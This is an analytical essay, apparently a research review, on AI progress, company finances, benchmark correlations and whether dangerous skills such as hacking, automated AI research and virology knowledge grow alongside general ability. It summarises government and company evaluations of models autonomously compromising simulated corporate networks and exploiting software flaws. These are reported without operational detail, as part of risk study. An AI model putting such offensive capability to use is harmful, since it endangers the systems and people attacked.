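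Quarterly accounts are firmer evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports, from the company's filing with the US financial regulator, that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion from July to September 2026. It spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue, after making an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar liabilities rather than from running the business.

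OpenAI loses much more on its operations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), citing press accounts of an investor presentation, reports revenue of about $10 billion for the same quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the loss. The smaller figure matches the "adjusted" margin that OpenAI gave investors, so the larger one may include costs that the adjustment removed. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company will use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

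If customers bought these systems only because investors were paying half the cost, the sales would be weak evidence of what the systems are worth. OpenAI's accounts alone don't rule this out, but it is unlikely to be the general explanation, because Anthropic's customers pay for almost all of its operating costs, including research on later models.

Such sales are strong evidence against the claim that nearly complete systems are worth little, but they cannot refute Yudkowsky's own, more guarded claim that the profits would not change the final outcome. His argument about permission has also held up so far, since Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI partly through its programming tool, a lightly regulated product of the kind he would have expected to succeed.

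Christiano forecast annual doubling for Codex, but such products have grown much faster. Anthropic's run rate rose about 930-fold in less than three years, doubling every three to four months. The steepest rise in the table, 3.4-fold from February to May 2026, began when the run rate was already $14 billion a year. This is a very fast version of the gradualist story, in which sales of existing products pay for better ones.

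The figures give some encouragement to Aguirre and other supporters of narrow tools, since they show that people will pay a great deal for systems well short of AGI. But customers are buying broad models, and increasingly ones that take actions. As Gwern would have expected, Anthropic sells such models despite having warned investors, according to NDTV Profit, that its agents need more computing power and that its models could behave in unintended ways.

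### What customers gain

By the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Few companies would spend that much more on a product they found useless, though some may still be experimenting.

Higher spending doesn't show that the customers' profits have risen. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. If all companies become more efficient, competition may force them to pass the savings on to their customers. Or the agents may speed up work that was never holding the business back.

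Writing code, for example, is only part of the work behind a software release, so a large speedup in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in output. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours, 36 of them spent coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13 and the whole release takes 77, so the team can produce 1.3 times as many releases in the same time.

Anthropic's staff numbers fit this pattern. The company said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, yet its workforce had grown by about 170% in a year. If AI had removed the need for people as well as the need to type code, a company with such good access to it would have had little reason to hire so many. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, but growing demand could account for much of that.

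These gains are far smaller than the growth Christiano forecast, which would add roughly $19 trillion to world output in its first year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $131 billion, or 0.13% of world output. Revenue understates what users gain, partly because more than 90% of weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing. But even a total gain of ten times the revenue would be only $1.3 trillion a year, and that gain would have built up over several years.

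Christiano's forecast has not failed, because output has not doubled in one year either. The evidence so far fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy will look ordinary until late in the process. It fits Davidson's model equally well, since he thought businesses would need around ten years to adopt AI for most of their work. Evidence would distinguish between the two views if AI became capable of most work and output still grew normally for years.

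Christiano's argument about competition depends more on investment than on output. Yudkowsky thought his model made it nearly impossible for investment to reach the trillions before the decisive system. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $900 billion, almost all of it on computing. This does not yet meet Christiano's forecast, because the money will pay for running models as well as for research and much of it is not due until after 2030, but it comes much closer than the output figures do.

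### What investors are paying for

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the company was worth around $2 trillion after trading began on the first day, about 25 times its October run rate.

Suppose the company stopped growing at $81 billion a year and eventually kept a quarter of that as profit. If investors paid 20 times its annual profit, it would be worth about $400 billion, a fifth of its actual $2 trillion price. The other four-fifths must rest on expected growth. Under the same assumptions, a fivefold rise in revenue would justify the full price, and the run rate rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026. An investor could expect a fivefold rise without a complete general system, from selling slightly better versions of today's products to more companies. Growth has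 slowed, however. Quarterly revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then rose 47% in the third.

We therefore can't tell from the price whether investors are betting on wider use or on AGI. Investors' comments suggest a mixture of motives. One told Moran that the market might be moving from investing in computing at any cost to valuing results. An analyst in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought that some buyers did not want to miss a rare opportunity, even though long-term profits were uncertain. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion privately. Since these companies make chips or rent out computing power, they may profit from Anthropic's spending even if its shares do poorly.

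Anthropic's spending commitments are a clearer sign that it is counting on the future. It expects about $452 billion of them to come due before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. That exceeds its entire present revenue, so current sales of today's products could not support the spending. But those products have earned enough to persuade lenders, suppliers and shareholders to pay for the next systems, and this is the part of the gradualist argument that matters most for who builds them. Investors have also backed AI companies with no product at all, which can only be a bet on the future.

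This evidence doesn't bear on Byrnes's forecast, because we can't tell from language model sales whether a half-finished version of his brain-like method would find customers. He also expects language models to stall. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index gives no sign of that yet, but a method can improve quickly for years before it stalls. If he is right that a few chips will be enough, many of the data centres that Anthropic has promised to pay for won't be needed to build the systems their backers hope for.

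## How progress is shared between general and specialised systems

Customers have mostly bought broad models. Whether developers could have sold them narrower ones with the same skills depends on whether a model's abilities have to rise together. If progress in one field always brings progress in the others, nobody can build an excellent programming system that knows little else. But if abilities rise together only because developers choose to improve them all at once, developers could build narrower systems instead. Researchers have looked for evidence in tables of test scores and in contests between general systems and specialised ones.

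### A common factor in test scores

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests ranked the models that had taken them. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

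Principal component analysis measures how much such scores have in common. The analyst takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and subtracts each test's average so that a score shows how far a model is above or below it. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out most. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The component's share of the variance is the fraction of the differences between models that it accounts for. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most remaining variance, and the analyst can repeat this until none is left.

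Here is an imaginary case with four models and two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Total, compared with average | Mathematics minus programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −40 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −40 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | +40 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | +40 | +20 |

The two tests vary equally, so the first component weights them equally and is in effect a model's total score, while the second is in effect the difference between its two scores. The squared totals sum to 6,400 and the squared differences to 1,600, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variance and the second for 20%. Someone who guessed a model's two scores from its total alone would be wrong by 10 points on each.

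Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the test scores of 77 open base models from 21 families. Base models are models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The tests ranged from general knowledge and common sense to mathematics and programming. The first component, which was close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming.

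Scores on simple tests that involve no actions could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. These tests therefore provided a lot of information about how well a model would act.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed newer models, using the 39 tests that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how the index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test on the same scale. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, with positive and fairly similar weights on the tests that counted most. The second had positive weights on tests in which a model acts, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all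 versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Epoch compared the size of this second component with that of components from random data and found it borderline significant. The remaining components looked like noise.

The fall from 80% to half doesn't show that abilities have become less correlated, because the two studies used different tests and different kinds of models, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. Even the number of factors depends on which scores are included. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study in 2023 found a single factor while another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). Its explanation is that neither set of tests covered enough of what AI systems can do. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's scale to four skills, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models.

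### What the correlations leave open

A developer who wants to leave out an ability needs to know what happens when she trains a model for other abilities but not that one. She can't learn this from a table of finished models, because it includes only what other developers chose to build.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same table. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Rich countries tend to have both good hospitals and good universities for a similar reason, although building one doesn't improve the other.

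Computing power may explain why models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first principal component of test scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. A company that can afford a larger model gets higher scores on most tests at once. This correlation doesn't show whether training a model on computer code makes it better at law.

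Comparing models of different ages also inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns. Suppose a group of older models averages 20 points on each of two tests and an equally large group of newer ones averages 80. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points and are uncorrelated with scores on the other. Combining the two groups would still produce a correlation of 0.9.

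The tables also omit the systems that would weaken the pattern most. AlphaFold, for example, is left out because it can't answer a legal question or repair a program. Yet it excels in its own field, which shows that at least some abilities can exist without the rest. A component that accounts for very little of the variance can still matter a great deal in practice, as the one missing step does in the 20-step job.

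Epoch regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. They have since become very good at it, as their olympiad results show, but this could be because Anthropic later worked on mathematics or because general ability caught up. Contests between general and specialised systems are more informative because the developer of a specialised system has deliberately favoured one field.

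### Finance and programming

The financial data company Bloomberg trained its own language model on 363 billion tokens (pieces of words) of financial text and 345 billion of general text (*BloombergGPT*, 2023). A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared Bloomberg's model with GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and with smaller models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100.

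| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Smaller model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the mood towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's specialised financial model on four of five tasks. Bloomberg's model had scored 75 on one of these tasks, where three older general models scored between 51 and 53, but it lost that advantage when the much stronger GPT-4 arrived. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better because it is larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising. A version of GPT-4 with extra financial training might have beaten both models.

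The smaller models remained competitive where the task was narrow and the answer had a fixed form. Finding names means labelling each word in a document, and Li and colleagues think GPT-4's training did little to improve that skill. The winning program was a simple statistical model trained on very similar agreements. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when it was trained on general text instead. A specialised system like this can perform very well on one kind of document and be useless on others.

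*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, which OpenAI ran on its own models. OpenAI started with o1, a general model that reasons step by step before it answers, and adapted it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It first trained the model further on hard programming problems, and then its engineers designed a procedure for the contest. The adapted system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had also written, and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. A scoring rule, which the engineers had tuned on earlier olympiads, chose up to 50 programs to submit for each problem.

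The next general model, o3, had more reinforcement learning, and nobody gave it a procedure for the contest. For each problem, it wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests | Olympiad points with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
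| o1-ioi, complete | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points out of 600. The adapted system finished near the middle of the human contestants, but it reached 362 points when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. Evidently it could write good programs but often failed to identify them. o3 had learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow program that was easy to get right and compared its output with that of the fast program. This checking did part of what the engineers' procedure was designed to do.

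Months of adaptation raised o1's rating by 541 points, while o3, the next general model, scored more than 1,000 points above o1. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, and o3 had newer training data, but the comparison still gives a rough sense of the relative size of the two gains.

Hand-built procedures are still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated a very large number of programs with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They then grouped, ranked and submitted the programs in much the same way, which was enough for a gold medal at the 2025 contest. Specialised engineering can therefore bring an ability to people without access to the strongest general model, if they can pay for the extra attempts.

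### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad shows the same sequence over three years. Contestants must write full proofs for six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they solved four problems, reaching the standard of a silver medal. They had more help than contestants get. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, according to a discussion of DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard*.

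In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) gives their scores as 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

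Publicly available models were further behind. All those tested in *MathArena* (2025) scored below 40% on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* nevertheless describes the gold medals as unsurprising. The same writer had said in March that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of what they needed for such problems, and that small improvements might be enough.

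Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July 2026 that their systems had perfect scores in the olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Jurnalul reports that the olympiad's graders marked the companies' solutions. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* adds that the investor Deedy Das tried the problems on four other systems, and all four got full marks. Three were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a start-up that concentrates on mathematics.

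The last four results are less certain, because AI agents based on Claude did the grading. In a test by Cline, a company that makes programming agents, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 (Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*). These differences are too small to affect the comparison with 2024. General models overtook DeepMind's specialised systems within a year and later earned full marks. Testing whether a system built for mathematics is now better than general models would require harder problems, because the contest can't distinguish between systems that earn full marks.

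### How the 2021 forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about this contest in November 2021, while looking for a near-term development they disagreed about. Christiano gave an AI gold medal by the end of 2025 a chance of under 4%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano thought that computer proofs had attracted little money and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky suspected that the field lacked one enabling trick and might advance quickly once someone found it.

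Christiano then looked through old problems and found that four correct solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold, and that in some years several of the six suit mechanical methods. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) he raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8%, but kept 4% for one solving the hardest problem. He recorded Yudkowsky's forecast as a flat 16%. The terms of the bet had also become stricter, because the AI had to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Any contest from 2022 to 2025 would count.

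Yudkowsky's original wording required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, and that condition was met. Christiano's terms were probably met too. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he hoped the question would be settled by whether the AI existed before the contest. Google's Deep Think model was already doing well on American olympiad problems in May 2025, two months before the contest, but outsiders can't check which version Google used or how.

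The standard way to score two forecasts is to compare the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcome. By their 2022 figures, Yudkowsky thought the event twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. By the figures from their first discussion, the ratio is at least four, and his share would be at least four-fifths. Christiano proposed this method himself, but added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would be reasonable to conclude little from the result. He also said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems. That seems closest to what happened, since there was one gold-medal year and each system left one problem unsolved.

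Both men thought the gold medal unlikely, and the result is better evidence of how fast progress was than of whether it was gradual or sudden. The number of problems solved rose steadily from four to five to six. Before 2024, however, no system had come near a medal, and the jump to silver was large. A gradualist can call the whole period a fast but ordinary rise, while Yudkowsky can say that nobody predicted that trend in advance.

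How AI reached gold is more relevant here than when. General language models did it, whereas the people who discussed the bet in 2022 mostly imagined a dedicated program. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, expected existing equation solvers to handle most of the geometry and thought that special methods for other types of problem might add enough points for a gold medal. He reasoned that such a program could win gold and still be unable to solve the hardest problem.

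### Proteins, genomes and weather

Specialised models remain the usual tools for predicting protein structures, analysing genomes and forecasting the weather, partly because of the data these tasks require. Language models learn mathematics and programming from text because mathematicians and programmers work in text. Biologists have written a great deal about proteins, but training on all of it wouldn't give a model the measured positions of the atoms. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of experimental structures that laboratories have deposited over half a century. Weather models learn from decades of measurements on a global grid. The human genome is about three billion letters long, and nobody has written an explanation of most of it, so genomic models find useful patterns by comparing the sequences themselves.

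The form of the answer also matters. A language model produces its output one token at a time. A weather map with a point at every quarter of a degree has about a million points, so giving five measurements for each point, at three tokens per measurement, would take about 15.6 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that takes 43 hours, and a forecast for six hours ahead would arrive a day and a half too late. A specialised model calculates the whole map at once. Proteins pose a similar difficulty because the answer is a set of positions in space that must all fit together. A molecule also stays the same when rotated, and designers can build this fact into a specialised model, whereas a general one would have to learn it from examples.

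Neither obstacle is permanent. A developer could train a general model on structures and weather maps and add a component that produces them, but this would repeat the specialised work inside a larger system. It is also often unnecessary, because a general agent can run AlphaFold and read the result, as a chemist does. The lead of specialised models in these fields therefore limits what a general model can do by itself, but is a poor guide to what it can do with access to them. It also means that a hazardous biological model need not be general.

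### Small models that cost less

Specialised models also remain in use where a general model could do the work but would cost too much. Epoch AI names Cursor's Tab as a prominent example. Tab suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, so it has to respond almost immediately, and programmers use it all day.

The saving from using a small model depends on volume. Suppose a general model costs a bank $1 per 1,000 headlines classified, while a small model of its own costs $20,000 to prepare and then one cent per 1,000. The small model becomes cheaper overall after about 20 million headlines. For smaller volumes, the general model is both cheaper and easier to set up. On the headlines in the 2023 comparison, a small model was also more accurate than a general one, scoring 95 points against 86.

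General models are also getting cheaper, which raises the number of headlines the bank needs to make a specialised system worth its cost. In Cline's olympiad test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for $3.23 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents, while the median human contestant scored 16. Someone who can accept a few mistakes can already buy broad ability at a price that once required a specialised system.

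### Practice that developers can't get

If abilities are largely separate, progress should be fastest where models can practise. A common version of this claim is that AI improves where a computer can check the answer, as with a program or a formal proof. Reed (2026) makes a broader argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI will take over AI research but denying that this would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field.

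Reed argues that models become good at what they get to practise, and that for most work the practice material does not exist. The internet contains enormous amounts of code, but for tasks such as negotiating a treaty or closing an investment deal it has mostly descriptions and advice. He compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary without ever showing it a game. In the board game Dominion, for example, he finds that a language model can write persuasively about strategy and still play badly.

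More efficient learning wouldn't help, because nobody has recorded the data a model would need. Reed doubts that simulation would help either. An AI that designs its own exercises can't tell whether they resemble the real task, so it may improve only at the exercises. He cites evidence that maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The problem is worse in business, where whether a product is good depends on choices that millions of customers have not yet made. The missing data can therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

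Reed gives an example of how slow the work is. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI developers, has described one engineer spending about a week on each failure it finds in a leading model. Earlier models gained whole groups of abilities when they got larger, but Reed sees no good evidence that gains from the newer method of training by trial and reward spread from one field to others in the same way.

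A reader of his essay replied that this spread might come suddenly. Small networks sometimes only memorise their training examples for a long time, then abruptly start applying the underlying rule to new ones. Nobody knows whether large models will do this across whole fields of work, so the reply shows only that Reed could be wrong. The reader also expected AI companies to get the data they need from industries where deployment is easy.

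Epoch gives a stronger reply in its account of the contingent world, because it accepts most of what Reed says. Even if every ability takes separate work, developers have the money and methods to do that work in many fields at once, and models will keep improving broadly for as long as investors and customers pay. At a week per failure, 1,000 engineers would deal with about 50,000 failures a year. AI companies have also already deployed their models on a very large scale. The steep rise on the Remote Labor Index came partly in fields such as architecture and animation, where no computer can grade the work reliably. Reed could answer that this progress came from the costly practice and deployment he describes. If so, his obstacle only slows the spread of ability to new fields, and how long the delay lasts depends mainly on spending.

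It gains the least time in programming. Reed himself exempts that field, because AI companies constantly write software and can learn from their own use of the models. Much of AI research and hacking is programming, so a developer could give a model practice at either without deploying it in the economy.

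## Whether dangerous abilities arrive with useful ones

Programmers and hackers need much the same skills, so a model may learn to hack simply by learning to program. If hacking takes separate training, a developer can choose not to provide it. Whether dangerous abilities come with useful ones is also a question in AI research and biology, though the evidence points to different answers.

### Hacking and programming

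In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it decided not to release to the public, largely because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks the model found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

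Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general strength in programming and reasoning, and says it did not explicitly train the model to have them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports a stronger statement from Anthropic, that it did not train the model on security-related tasks. These statements differ because a company could include security exercises in its programming training without intending to produce a model that can carry out attacks.

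In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an AI developer who claims no inside information doubts Anthropic's explanation. The model's gains were huge in cybersecurity, substantial in programming and smaller in most other fields. In the developer's experience, a sharp gain in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it. Hacking suits training by trial and reward because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked.

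Models' hacking ability was already growing quickly before Mythos Preview, which limits how much special training in cyberattack could explain. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The sceptical developer thinks Mythos Preview was probably the first model with serious training in cyberattack. If so, the earlier growth happened without such training, which can account only for the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded the trend.

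Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and estimates that amount at about seven months of progress, with a range of three to 13 months. By this estimate, a developer who refused to train models for hacking would have reached the same ability about seven months later. The estimate would be wrong if companies had been training models to hack for years without disclosing it.

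Skill at ordinary software work has grown at a similar rate. METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks, and AISI calculates from its results that the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every 4.2 months over roughly the same period. A common source for both skills would explain the similar rates, but developers working equally hard on both might also explain them.

The sceptic also believes that a model has to learn programming first. A model that never succeeds at an attack earns no rewards, so it has nothing to learn from. Programming skill makes the first successes possible, and special training then improves the model quickly. The two accounts differ on the final stage of learning to hack, but in both, ordinary commercial training supplies most of what the model needs.

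### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. In one simulation, a model has to take over a company's network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

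In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed three. The newer Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attempts at a second simulation that no model had solved before.

In a test like this, a small gain in reliability at each step can cause a large gain in the share of attempts finished. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes three attempts in ten then succeeds at each step 96.3% of the time, and one that finishes six in ten succeeds 98.4% of the time. The real steps vary in difficulty, and with only ten attempts per version, chance could account for part of the difference.

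The average number of steps Opus 4.6 completed matters for an expert attacker who could do the other steps. The model might have saved such an expert about half the work, but it would have been little use to a novice who needed it to do the whole job.

The simulated network had no one defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but that its success against well-defended ones is uncertain.

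Hacking also consists of several abilities, which have advanced at different times. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, and sees clear evidence of a leap only in exploiting. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to about 3.6 times its 2025 level in May 2026, but much of the rise may reflect more searching, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

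Earlier general models were apparently already good at finding flaws, and defenders could use them. Mythos Preview made it much easier to turn a known flaw into a working attack. But part of that skill also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms.

In 2026, OpenAI applied the "High" and "Critical" risk levels of its safety framework to models it had built for ordinary customers. High is for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical is for models that could open new ones. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming product launched in February, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra, its flagship general model, Critical.

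### AI research uses the skills customers pay for

AI research overlaps with ordinary programming even more than hacking does. Researchers write code to prepare data, train models, run tests and diagnose failed experiments. Anthropic's customers pay for the same skills, and the company could hardly remove them from its models without giving up its most successful product.

These skills have so far sped up research less than one might expect. Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but the company has found no sustained doubling of research speed. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors in their judgement would distort the index.

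The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Davidson's estimates for a similar degree of automation are close to this. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because its own share takes time and experiments have to wait for chips.

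Anthropic's danger threshold for automated research is also a doubling of the pace, with two years of progress compressed into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concludes that the model does not cross this threshold. The model's abilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, as would happen if AI were already speeding up its own development, but Anthropic attributed the rise to other causes. It was less confident that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold than it had been for any previous model.

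In AI research, the useful ability has come first, but no obvious boundary separates it from the dangerous one. To double a laboratory's speed, a model that already writes most of its code would need to do more of the remaining work, such as choosing which experiments to run and noticing that a promising result is a mistake. It would not need any forbidden knowledge, and customers would want it to have the same skills. If those skills improve gradually, the company should see smaller speedups before its research speed doubles, as Christiano expects. Yudkowsky could reply that the ability still missing is judgement about what to try, which a model might acquire suddenly.

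### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A language model can learn biology from text, but a person or a robot has to do the laboratory work. What models know may therefore be weak evidence of what they enable people to do.

In 2025, general models outscored many experts on written tests. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, with 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists answered questions from their own specialities with access to the internet and got 22% right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. OpenAI offered o3 as a general reasoning model, and its skill at virology came with its other abilities. The same model also beat OpenAI's specially adapted system at competitive programming.

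In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the knowledge in language models helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of virology-related laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About 5% of those with models did, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

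These percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Even if ten people with models had finished and five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether they gave beginners a modest advantage, and it provides no direct evidence about newer models or experts.

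The results of the written test and the trial are consistent. A beginner may get excellent advice and still contaminate a sample, or fail to notice a detail that the model would need in order to help. A trained scientist can do the practical steps and might gain more from an answer that fills one gap. Biology therefore resembles the simulated cyberattack, except that more of the missing steps are physical, so a better language model cannot simply take them over.

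Anthropic's assessments also suggest that abilities in hacking and biology need not advance together. Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models, yet Anthropic judged its profile for known biological and chemical weapons effectively similar to theirs for the overall risk assessment. The company considered the risk of catastrophe from such weapons very low but not negligible. In June 2026 it judged that the next model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and its judgements concern the overall risk as well as the model's knowledge.

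### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

The clearest statistical evidence that hazardous knowledge comes with general ability is in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren, Basart and colleagues. They examined whether tests presented as measures of safety measured anything besides general ability. They calculated a general score for each model from the common factor in its results on ordinary tests, then compared that score with the model's scores on the safety tests.

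One of these tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with higher general scores tended strongly to score higher on WMDP, where a higher score means more hazardous knowledge. Ordinary progress was therefore making models more hazardous by this measure. Scores also rose with general ability on some other safety tests where a higher score is better, which allowed a company to present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

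Part of the correlation comes from the choice of questions. The question writers left out the most sensitive information and tested closely related knowledge, much of which a good biology or computing student would learn anyway. A model that does well on a university biology exam must know something about how viruses spread. The correlation therefore shows that models acquire this surrounding knowledge as they improve, but not that they acquire the particular facts or practical skill an attacker would need.

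It also has the weakness Epoch AI found in other tables of finished models, because few of the models compared came from developers who had seriously tried to leave out hazardous knowledge. Filtering the training data or suppressing the knowledge afterwards might produce a different result.

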